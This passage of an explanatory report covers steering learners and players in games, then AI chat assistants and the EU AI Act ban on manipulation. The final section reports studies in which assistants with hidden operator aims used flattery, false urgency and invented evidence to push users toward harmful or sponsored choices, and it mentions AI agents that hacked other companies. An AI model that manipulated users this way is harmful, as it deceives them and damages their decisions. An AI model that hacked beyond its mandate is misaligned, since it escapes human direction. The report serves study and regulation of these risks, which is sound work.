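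An algorithm that knows the learner's rule can work out the learner's current scores from past play and plan its moves to change them. Steering is then a control problem, in which the algorithm may give up points now to make its preferred option more attractive to the learner later.

In the follow-up game, suppose an officer starts out expecting no follow-up. After each application, the officer updates the scores for approving and rejecting, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest result and 0.9 on the old score, then picks the option with the higher score. The algorithm has to follow up on seven applications in a row, earning nothing each time, before the score for approving is higher. After that, following up on about six in every eleven applications keeps the officer approving, and the algorithm averages about 2.45 points.

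That is close to the 2.5 the algorithm could approach by committing to a rule the officer knew in advance. It doesn't need to announce a rule here because the officer predicts future follow-up from past follow-up. But the plan requires knowing how quickly the officer learns, and a real officer would also make some choices at random.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a player who does not know a learner's payoffs cannot steer the learner to a Stackelberg equilibrium if the player knows only that the learner has no regret in the long run. A learner has no regret in the long run if the average gap between what they earned and what the best single strategy would have earned shrinks toward zero.

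A no-regret guarantee limits how badly a learner does on average, but it doesn't determine how they respond to particular moves. Steering is possible for narrower classes of learner whose behaviour reveals their payoffs. The paper's two examples are a learner who repeatedly adjusts their strategy in the direction that raises their payoff, and one who uses a related method, stochastic mirror ascent, with settings that the steering player knows.

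The impossibility result is consistent with the third cursor experiment, in which the machine succeeded without knowing the person's costs. Participants there usually settled near their best response within a trial, so the machine could measure each policy's effect directly. The impossibility result also covers learners who respond in much less convenient ways.

### When a learner can go in every direction

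The game can limit where a player can steer a learner, even when the player has full knowledge of that learner. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, derive exact conditions for steering one family of learners. These learners add up what each option would have earned so far and give more probability to options with higher totals. A penalty, called a regulariser, keeps them from putting all the probability on one option too quickly. The steering player, or controller, can change only the probabilities of its own moves.

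Zhang and colleagues prove that the controller can steer a single learner to any mix of options, each with a probability above zero, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The controller has a neutral strategy that uses all its moves and makes every option equally good for the learner.
- The controller's moves can change the learner's relative totals in enough independent directions, which means two directions for a learner with three options.

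The controller can hold the learner in place by playing the neutral strategy. Because this strategy uses every move, the controller can also play any move slightly more or less often, and so push the learner forward or backward along each direction.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. Playing each move a third of the time is neutral, and the controller can favour any move to make the learner shift toward the move that beats it. The controller could therefore get the learner to play rock 80 percent of the time, then keep them there by returning to equal thirds.

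A small change to the payoffs removes this control. In Zhang and colleagues' second example, the learner gets 3 points instead of 0 when both players choose scissors. The only neutral strategy is now to play rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third and paper never. The controller can no longer push in every direction, as the learner's payoffs show:

| Controller plays | Learner's payoff from rock | Average of paper and scissors |
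|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | −1 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 1 | 1 |

No move by the controller makes rock better than the average of the other two options. A common form of this rule starts with equal probabilities and weights the options exponentially by their totals. A learner who follows it will never play rock more than a third of the time, even if the controller knows everything about them.

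One controller can sometimes steer several learners at once, even with fewer independent moves than there are quantities to control. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a controller with three moves steers three learners who each choose between two options. The controller can push in only two independent directions at a time, but the order of the pushes matters, so a suitable sequence can produce net movement in a third direction. Similarly, a driver can shift a car sideways into a tight parking space by combining steering with forward and backward movement.

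These results concern the probability of each choice, and they assume the learner never considers why the controller's play keeps changing. A learner who realised the controller was responding to them would stop following the rule that the steering depends on.

### Users who steer the algorithm

People can also take the lead against an algorithm that adapts to them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models this with users of a service that recommends whatever will keep them engaged longest. Each user has a deliberate side that decides whether to accept a recommendation and an impulsive side that determines how long they stay. The users commit to how often to accept each kind of item, and the algorithm responds optimally.

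In one of the paper's examples, a person wants calm music for work but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the person listens for 40 minutes after accepting the singer and 20 minutes after accepting calm music. The service will favour the singer unless the person accepts recommendations of the singer less than half the time.

Refusing has an immediate cost, because the person still enjoys the singer to some extent. Let calm music be worth 10 points to them and the singer 8. If most other users prefer the singer, the service recommends the singer first, and the person has to refuse once to show that they are different. Someone who values each later recommendation at γ times the one before it gains from refusing when:

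γ × 10 / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

The left side is the value of getting nothing now and calm music from then on, and the right side is the value of accepting the singer every time. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if γ is above 0.8. The paper states this condition in terms of a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than five recommendations here. In general, the horizon must exceed the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two items' values.

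If the singer were worth 9.5 points, the person would have to look more than 20 recommendations ahead. Steering therefore requires the most foresight when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one, which is also when the person loses least by accepting it. Users who do not look far enough ahead accept the tempting item every time, so the outcome favors the algorithm even though the users lead.

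If enough users want calm music and refuse the singer often enough, the service will recommend calm music from the start, and nobody will have to sacrifice anything to show what they want.

A small design change can make steering easier for the others. If the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes 1 point of effort, they can identify themselves by pressing it while still accepting the singer almost half the time. When the singer is worth 8 points, this shortens the required horizon from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The paper's derivation requires that pressing the button take some effort, but not too much.

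The model has not been tested on people. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each group of users behaves. For example, the service must have learned that people who want calm music refuse the singer before it can identify them by that refusal. In the model, each group commits as a single player, but real listeners decide separately, and the service may learn little from one person's refusals if others with the same preference keep accepting.

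## Guiding several players with recommendations, payments and sharing rules

As with the music listeners, each person's best choice in a group often depends on what the others do, which gives an outsider a way to influence them all. A mediator is an outsider that makes no moves in the game but can send the players recommendations, promise them payments or divide up what they produce. It can be an algorithm, such as a route planner that advises many drivers at once.

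### Recommendations that players have reason to follow

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Driver 1's payoff comes first.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash in one game out of nine and average 4.67 points each.

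Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. Both drivers know how it picks. The obedience condition requires that following a recommendation be a best response for the person who receives it, and there are two cases to check:

- A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve. Obeying pays 7 and swerving pays 6.
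- A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to swerve or to go straight. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going straight pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does. A set of probabilities is called a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every recommendation, obeying is best when the others obey. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. This one gives each driver 5 points on average, compared with 4.5 if they tossed a coin to decide who swerves.

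This mediator knows nothing about the road or the drivers that the drivers don't know, unlike the prosecutor, who persuaded a judge by controlling the evidence about guilt. It influences the drivers by keeping each recommendation private. If a driver told to swerve learned that the other had been told the same, that driver could get 7 instead of 6 by going straight.

The obedience condition also limits what the mediator can achieve. Suppose it recommends that both drivers swerve with probability c, and splits the remaining probability evenly between the two outcomes where only one swerves. A driver told to swerve will obey only if 6c + 2(1 − c)/2 is at least 7c, so c can be at most 1/2. At c = 1/2, each driver averages 5.25. Both would get 6 if they always swerved, but a driver who was sure the other would swerve would go straight to get 7.

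A mediator that advises the same drivers twice can do better, because its later recommendations can punish disobedience. In the first game it tells both to swerve. If both obey, it uses the 5.25-point scheme in the second game. If one goes straight, it tells that driver to swerve in the second game and the other to go straight. A driver who disobeys in the first game gets 7 + 2 = 9 points in total, while one who obeys gets 6 + 5.25 = 11.25.

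*Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) gives a method for computing recommendations over many steps. The method works backward from the last step and requires that obeying be each player's best choice in every situation that could arise. The two-game example contradicts the paper's claim that a mediator does just as well when it bases its recommendations only on the current situation. A mediator that ignored the first game could secure at most 21 points for the two drivers together, while the one that punishes disobedience secures 22.5.

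### Which recommendations people follow

Following the mediator's recommendation is a player's best response only if the player expects the others to follow theirs. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the mediator, so experiments are needed to find out whether recommendations work.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people, mostly undergraduates, play Chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents. Two players who swerved got 7 points each, a lone swerver got 3 while the other got 9, and a crash paid nothing. In 20 of the rounds, each player received a private recommendation. The experimenters announced the probabilities behind the recommendations and stressed that following them was optional. Each participant faced one of four schemes:

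| Recommended outcomes | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matches expected if players ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve 1/3, one swerves 2/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| One swerves, always | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| One swerves 80%, crash 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| Both swerve 80%, one swerves 20% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often choices would match the recommendations by coincidence if people played the Nash equilibrium in which both players choose at random. That equilibrium has a payoff of 5.4 in this version of the game.

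The fourth scheme offers the highest payoff but fails the obedience condition. A player told to swerve knows that the other was also told to swerve in eight cases out of nine, so going straight would yield 8 on average and swerving 6.56. Participants followed these recommendations barely more often than chance would predict, and the rate fell to 51 percent in the last five rounds, so they were evidently not just obeying instructions.

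The third scheme passes the test but had little effect. A player told to go straight expects 6 points from obeying and 5.67 from swerving, if the other player obeys. This advantage is so small that a little doubt about whether the other player will obey removes the reason to obey. Duffy and Feltovich found that participants who obeyed more often earned more under the first two schemes, but not under the third. A mediator therefore seems able to move people toward better outcomes than they would reach unaided, but has much more trouble leading them to worse ones.

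An earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma, which Duffy and Feltovich describe, also suggests that people are less likely to follow recommendations when they doubt that others will. Participants followed about 80 percent of recommendations, and typically more in variations such as playing against a computer program that always followed its recommendations.

Partial obedience is a bigger problem for a mediator with a group than for an adviser with one client. Under the most successful scheme, both members of a pair obeyed only 53 percent of the time. If ten people each obeyed 73 percent of the time, independently, all ten would obey in about 4 percent of rounds. Average earnings were also only slightly higher under that scheme (5.44 points) than without recommendations (5.39 points). The evidence on obedience is limited because, although there were 192 participants, people in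 the same session influence each other and each scheme had only four sessions. The main test could not produce a p-value below 0.0625, which the researchers counted as significant.

### Recommending without knowing the payoffs

Duffy and Feltovich set the payoffs themselves, but a route planner does not know how much each driver minds a delay. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator that knows which actions the players can take but not their payoffs. In each round, the mediator announces the probabilities of its recommendations, sends each player a recommendation privately and sees what everyone does.

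The mediator can learn about the missing payoffs by observing when players disobey. In the first version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight instead of swerving gains 1 point if the other swerves and loses 2 if the other goes straight. Suppose the mediator tells this driver to swerve and varies the probability that the other has been told to swerve too. The driver obeys until that probability passes 2/3. The mediator can find this threshold by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. The threshold implies that the possible loss is twice the possible gain, which is enough to check the obedience condition, although it doesn't distinguish 1 and 2 points from 10 and 20.

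With more than two options, what the mediator can learn depends on how people choose. Alanqary and colleagues compare consistent players, who always take their best option, with less consistent ones, who may take any option at least as good as the recommended one. The less consistent players reveal more, because over time the mediator sees every option they prefer to its recommendation. Consistent players reveal only their favourites, and the paper gives an example of two games with different payoffs that the mediator could not tell apart with any series of recommendations to such players.

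The mediator can still learn to give advice that people follow. It guesses the payoffs, computes a correlated equilibrium for that guess, and uses it until someone disobeys. The disobedience shows that the guess was wrong and also rules out other possible payoffs. The mediator then takes its next guess from near the centre of those that remain. Alanqary and colleagues prove that, with either kind of player, the total incentive to disobey grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks toward zero. Their bound also grows with the number of combinations of choices. Ten drivers with two routes each have 1,024 combinations, and 20 drivers have over a million.

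These mathematical results assume that players respond only to the current recommendation. A driver who realised that the mediator was learning from disobedience could exploit it by going straight every time. That driver would look like someone who gains from going straight whatever the other driver does, so the mediator's best advice would be for the other driver to swerve.

### Promises that cost nothing when they work

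A mediator that can pay people does not need them to trust each other. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and earns them 4 points each, while hunting hare earns a hunter 3 points whatever the other does.

| Hunter's choice | If the other hunts stag | If the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, no promise | 4 | 0 |
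| Stag, with a promise of 3.1 to anyone left hunting it alone | 4 | 3.1 |

Without the promise, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Hunting stag is worth the risk only to a hunter who thinks the other will join with probability above 3/4. With the promise, hunting stag is a dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other hunter does. Both therefore hunt stag, and the mediator pays nothing because neither is left alone.

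Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, developed the general theory. Their mediator cannot change the rules, forbid options or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. It also assumes very little about the players, just that they avoid dominated options, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. An outcome has a k-implementation if suitable promises lead such players to it at a cost of at most k. For a single outcome z, the lowest possible cost is:

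k(z) = sum over all players of (the most the player could get by changing only their own choice − the player's payoff at z)

At a Nash equilibrium each of these differences is zero, so the promises cost nothing. In Chicken, when both drivers are meant to swerve, each could gain 1 point by going straight, so the mediator pays a total of 2 points every time they both swerve.

A mediator can induce a bad equilibrium as cheaply as a good one. Suppose it instead promises 1.1 points to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Hunting hare then earns 4.1 points if the other hunts stag, more than the 4 from joining the stag hunt. If the other hunts hare, hunting hare is still better than hunting stag alone. Both hunters therefore choose hare and get 3 points each instead of 4, and the mediator pays nothing because neither hunts stag. Promises that only add to the hunters' payoffs can thus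 leave both worse off than they would have been without the mediator.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that promises can also secure any correlated equilibrium at zero cost. The mediator sends its private recommendations and promises a large payment to anyone who obeys when another player does not. In the first version of Chicken, a promise of 15 points is enough to make obeying the best choice whatever the other driver does. This would remove the doubt about whether others will obey, which seems to have weakened obedience in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment.

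The method works only if the mediator can see what everyone does and the players trust it to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave collusion as an open problem. Under the 15-point promise, two drivers who have both been told to swerve can agree that one will go straight. Together they then collect 7 + 2 + 15 = 24 points instead of 12, which they can share. The stag hunters can't gain this way, because together they get 3 + 3.1 = 6.1 points if one abandons the other and 8 if they both hunt the stag. The mediator also has to pay whenever one player makes a mistake.

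Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose using these tools on companies that choose AI agents to negotiate for them. In one example, two companies do better if their agents use the same format. If both use ordinary language, the first company gets 5 points and the second gets 3. If both use a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first company 6 points if it chooses ordinary language and the second does not. Ordinary language is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does, and the second company, foreseeing this, chooses it too.

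That solves the coordination problem for free, but the first company always gets the format it prefers. The mediator could instead toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both companies, which is a correlated equilibrium and gives each company 4 points on average. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider payments practical on platforms that already charge for usage and can adjust their prices. Open-source projects often have no central authority that could pay or charge anyone.

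### Paying people who learn from experience

A promise works immediately only on people who understand it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) considers players who learn over many rounds. The only assumption about the players is that their average regret per round, with payments counted as earnings, shrinks to zero. The mediator wants them to settle on a chosen equilibrium while its average payment also shrinks to zero. A machine that can only play against such a learner cannot always steer it, but this mediator knows the players' payoffs and can add to them.

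The stag hunt shows why steering is possible. With a promise of 3.1, stag beats hare by at least 0.1 points in every round, so each choice of hare adds at least 0.1 to a hunter's regret. If each hunter's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100 points, each has chosen hare at most 1,000 times, and the mediator has paid the other hunter at most 3,100 points, or 0.31 per round. For many learning algorithms, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After a million rounds it would be at most 1,000 points, so each hunter would have chosen hare at most 1 percent of the time, and the average payment to each would be at most 0.031 per round.

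Promising a larger payment can reduce the average amount the mediator pays. If the mediator promises 4 points, stag beats hare by at least 1 point. This gives the hunters a stronger reason to stop choosing hare, and each can choose it at most 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds. The average payment is then at most 0.04 instead of 0.31.

In some games, a promise that costs nothing only makes the target choice tie with another option, so a learner has no reason to switch to the target. Zhang, Farina and colleagues therefore add a small bonus, α. When the game's own payoffs run from 0 to 1, a player who complies receives α if everyone else complies and 1 + α if someone does not. Complying is then always better by at least α. A larger bonus speeds up learning, but the mediator must keep paying it after everyone complies, so the best bonus shrinks as the planned number of rounds T increases.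 With square-root regret, the average payment and the departures from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

A fixed total budget cannot guarantee success, however large it is. Suppose both hunters are choosing hare and the mediator has 30 points to spend. To give either hunter a reason to switch, it must offer more than 3 points for hunting stag alone. One hunter can accept and collect the points while the other stays with hare. This can happen at most nine times before the budget runs out, and both then go back to hare for good. Those few rounds add only a limited amount of regret, so over a long enough run their average regret still shrinks to zero. This is the only assumption made about the hunters, and they can meet it while almost never hunting stag together.

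This is a limit on what the mediator can guarantee. Some hunters might get used to hunting stag after a few paid rounds and never go back, so a fixed budget would be enough for them.

The mediator needs to know the game's payoffs, the planned number of rounds and a limit on the players' regret. It also has to observe their choices, which is harder in games with several stages, where it may see what happened but not what players would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that in this case no fixed cap on individual payments is high enough for every game. If the situation that calls for a payment arises in only one round in 100, the promised payment has to be 100 times as large to have the same average effect. Steering is still possible if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, but the guarantee is much weaker, and halving the average payment takes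 256 times as many rounds.

Payments alone can also fail if the target requires players to randomise. The mediator can steer learners to any correlated equilibrium if it also gives players private recommendations and pays them to follow those recommendations.

### A sharing rule designed to win votes

These guarantees need thousands of rounds, far more than most groups of people will play. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a model of how people behave to train an artificial mediator for a ten-round game.

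Each group had four players. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a sharing rule determined how much each player got back. Players had to work out the rule from their own payouts.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute everything, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

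| Fund divided | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal division, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute. Division by coins contributed removes that temptation but preserves the inequality. Division by fraction favours the poorer players, but the rich player gets back half of what they put in. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions declined under equal division and rose under division by coins. Under division by fraction, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not.

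Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on data from human games to imitate how people contribute and vote. They then used reinforcement learning to find the sharing rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on people, added the new data and repeated the process. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly trained an adversary on a model of human learners, but Koster and colleagues aimed to please the people being modelled.

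In the main tests, new groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to use in a final round played for more money.

| Rival rule | New participants | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 2,508 across the first three rows | 66.2% |
| Division by coins contributed | | 60.8% |
| Division by fraction of endowment | | 54.5% |
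| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. Compared with the learned rule, they were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave smaller rewards to poorer players who contributed a large share of the little they had.

The learned rule is fairly easy to describe because it has no memory. It depends only on the fractions of their endowments that the rich player and the others contributed in the current round. It broadly follows division by fraction, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have. When all four players started with the same amount, it rewarded contributions more than proportionally. *Deep mechanism design* suggests that this helped people who did not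 know the rule learn faster that contributing paid off.

The learned rule's advantage over its closest rival, division by fraction, depended on the endowments. When everyone had 10 coins, the learned rule won 64.5 percent of the votes. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4 percent, which was not significantly different from a tie.

The model of behaviour used in training mattered when endowments were unequal. The rule trained on simulated rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. Rich human players stopped contributing in response, which shrank the fund and left the poorer players worse off too. When endowments were equal, the two learned rules did about equally well.

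### Who chose the objective, and how players could game the rule

Koster and colleagues present voting as a way to avoid building their own values into the algorithm, but they chose majority support as the goal, gave each player one vote regardless of wealth, and picked the rival rules. A different standard, such as the payout of the worst-off player or unanimous consent, could have produced a different rule. Even a winning rule can leave many people dissatisfied. Division by fraction, one of the rivals, lost to the algorithm's rule but still received 45.5 percent of the votes.

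The rich player was outnumbered three to one but had some protection, because that player would stop contributing if a rule took too much. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this protection, so an algorithm trained to win a majority could take from that minority without doing worse on its training objective.

Players in the experiments had little opportunity to game the rule, because they had only ten rounds to work it out and the researchers knew exactly how many coins each player had. Outside the laboratory, people could hide their wealth. Under division by fraction, which the learned rule resembles, this can leave a rich player better off. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 and poorer players who contribute everything, a rich player who contributes all 10 coins ends the round with 6.4, and one who contributes nothing keeps 10. A rich player who pretends to have only 2 coins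 and contributes both looks as generous as everyone else, gets back 3.2 coins and, with the 8 hidden ones, finishes with 11.2. The poorer players get 3.2 each instead of the 6.4 they would have got if the rich player had contributed everything.

Players could also try to influence the training. The algorithm learned how much it could take from rich players by observing when they stopped contributing. If rich players knew this, they could hold back coins while the researchers collected data, accepting lower earnings for a few rounds to get a more generous rule later. The participants had no reason to do this, because the researchers tested each new version of the rule on different people.

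## Hidden steering by chat assistants and the European ban on manipulation

A chat assistant chooses which facts to mention, which options to list and which one to recommend, and it can adapt these choices to each reply the user gives. Users seldom know what the operator has instructed it to achieve.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed decisions with one of three assistants, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a likely scam, a product that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and a cheap product with costly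 subscription fees. For emotional problems, they were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The second had the hidden aim of promoting one of the harmful options. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points if the user came to prefer that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of 11 tactics from psychology, including flattery, false urgency and invented evidence.

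| Assistant | Purchases: shift to harmful option | Purchases: shift to good option | Emotional problems: shift to harmful option | Emotional problems: shift to good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases.)

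The hidden aim raised harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. Sabour and colleagues also counted moves from one harmful option to another as harmful shifts, so not every such shift left the person worse off. The fall in shifts to the good option is clearer evidence of harm.

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. But besides its hidden objective, the assistant without the list had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o could find effective tactics without a list, but a commercial aim alone might have had less effect.

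Few participants mentioned any suspicion. In the purchase scenarios, 13 percent of those who used the second assistant and 29 percent of those who used the third commented on signs of an ulterior motive, and most in both groups found the assistant helpful. But the choices were hypothetical, so a careless decision had no real consequences for participants.

### Steering a real choice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested newer models on a choice with a small but real stake. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick an e-book to keep. One fifth of the books, chosen at random, were "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

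People chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time when they used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. With a chat assistant that listed those books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8 percent, which was not significantly different. When the assistant was told to persuade them, it was 61.2 percent. The results were similar for all five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The steering therefore came mostly from what the assistant wrote rather than from the order of the list.

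Instructions to persuade covertly reduced the share to 40.7 percent but made the steering harder to spot. Salvi and colleagues scored participants on how accurately they named the promoted books, and the average fell from 17.9 to 9.5 percent. An operator can therefore reduce the risk of discovery by giving up some influence.

It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Sponsored books were no worse than others on average, and participants who had faced persuasion were about as willing as the rest to keep their book instead of taking a dollar.

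A user who suspects steering may have an easy defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier test in which most of 23 models, when nudged by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. A short request from the user cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people who don't suspect steering have little reason to make the request.

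### What warnings change

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw that label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

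Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave more detailed warnings. They had 488 Americans seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. They adapted the assistant from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in conversations with hidden incentives. After the third reply, about half the participants began to see labels on manipulative replies. Clicking a label showed the tactic, the phrase that used it and the incentive behind it.

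In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a separate program monitored the conversation and warned the user when it detected manipulation such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. Salvi and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which participants knew in advance that the assistant would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

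| Experiment | What people learned | Influence without disclosure | Influence with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That they were talking to an AI | 12.6-point shift in attitude | 13.1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The above, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6-point shift in attitude | 6.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the assistant was promoting | 61.2% picked a sponsored book | 55.5% |
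| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | That a reply might be manipulative, as it appeared | 71.7% followed the steered advice | 53.7% |
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and incentive behind each reply | 15.3-point shift in belief | 3.3 |

The AI label probably failed because at least 98 percent of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot even without a label. Disclosing the chatbot's aim did give them new information, and that halved its influence.

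The "Sponsored" label also revealed an aim, but the drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The difference may be due to what each disclosure implied about the advice. A sponsored book can still be good, so a reader who likes its description has no strong reason to reject it, whereas an assistant whose aim is to get its user to take financial risks is a poor source of financial advice.

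The large effect in Smith and colleagues' experiment depended on labels that real users would not have. These came from the assistant's own plan, in which it recorded its tactic and incentive before writing each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human coders agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model barely agreed with either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' warnings, in contrast, came from a program that read only the conversation. They reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the experiment had only 150 participants across five groups. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, and neither did requiring them to write a response to each warning.

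People can also be swayed by a bias they know about. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,800 people recruited to talk to a chatbot about a real personal dispute. The chatbot treated their behaviour as justified. A banner warning of this tendency changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

### The European prohibition

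Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. It applies to anyone who markets such a system in the EU or uses it there. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain what a regulator would have to establish. All of the following elements must be present:

- **Technique.** The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.
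- **Material distortion.** The technique has the objective or effect of substantially changing someone's behaviour. Minor influence does not count. The effect need not have happened yet, provided it is likely.
- **Impaired informed decision.** The technique appreciably reduces the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to one they would not otherwise have made. By the Commission's definition, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour.
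- **Significant harm.** The resulting behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

A system that learned manipulative tactics during training can violate the article even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission would, however, excuse incidental manipulation if the provider had taken suitable precautions. The article also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so awareness is not a complete defence. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but may consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalised.

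*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes technique from effect. Its experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India separately measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. A regulator would need evidence of both, and evidence that the cues caused the change.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission recommends interpreting the prohibition narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the prohibition means.

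The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists manipulation first among the prohibited practices. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, added a ninth prohibition, effective from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

There appears to have been no public enforcement case under Article 5(1)(a), which national authorities enforce, by early December 2026. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the EU's AI Office, which oversees AI model developers, was adding 38 staff when its enforcement work began that summer. The Commission names harmful manipulation among the risks it covers, but the first enforcement test, described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns hacking. The office is investigating OpenAI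 and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

### Two cases under the prohibition

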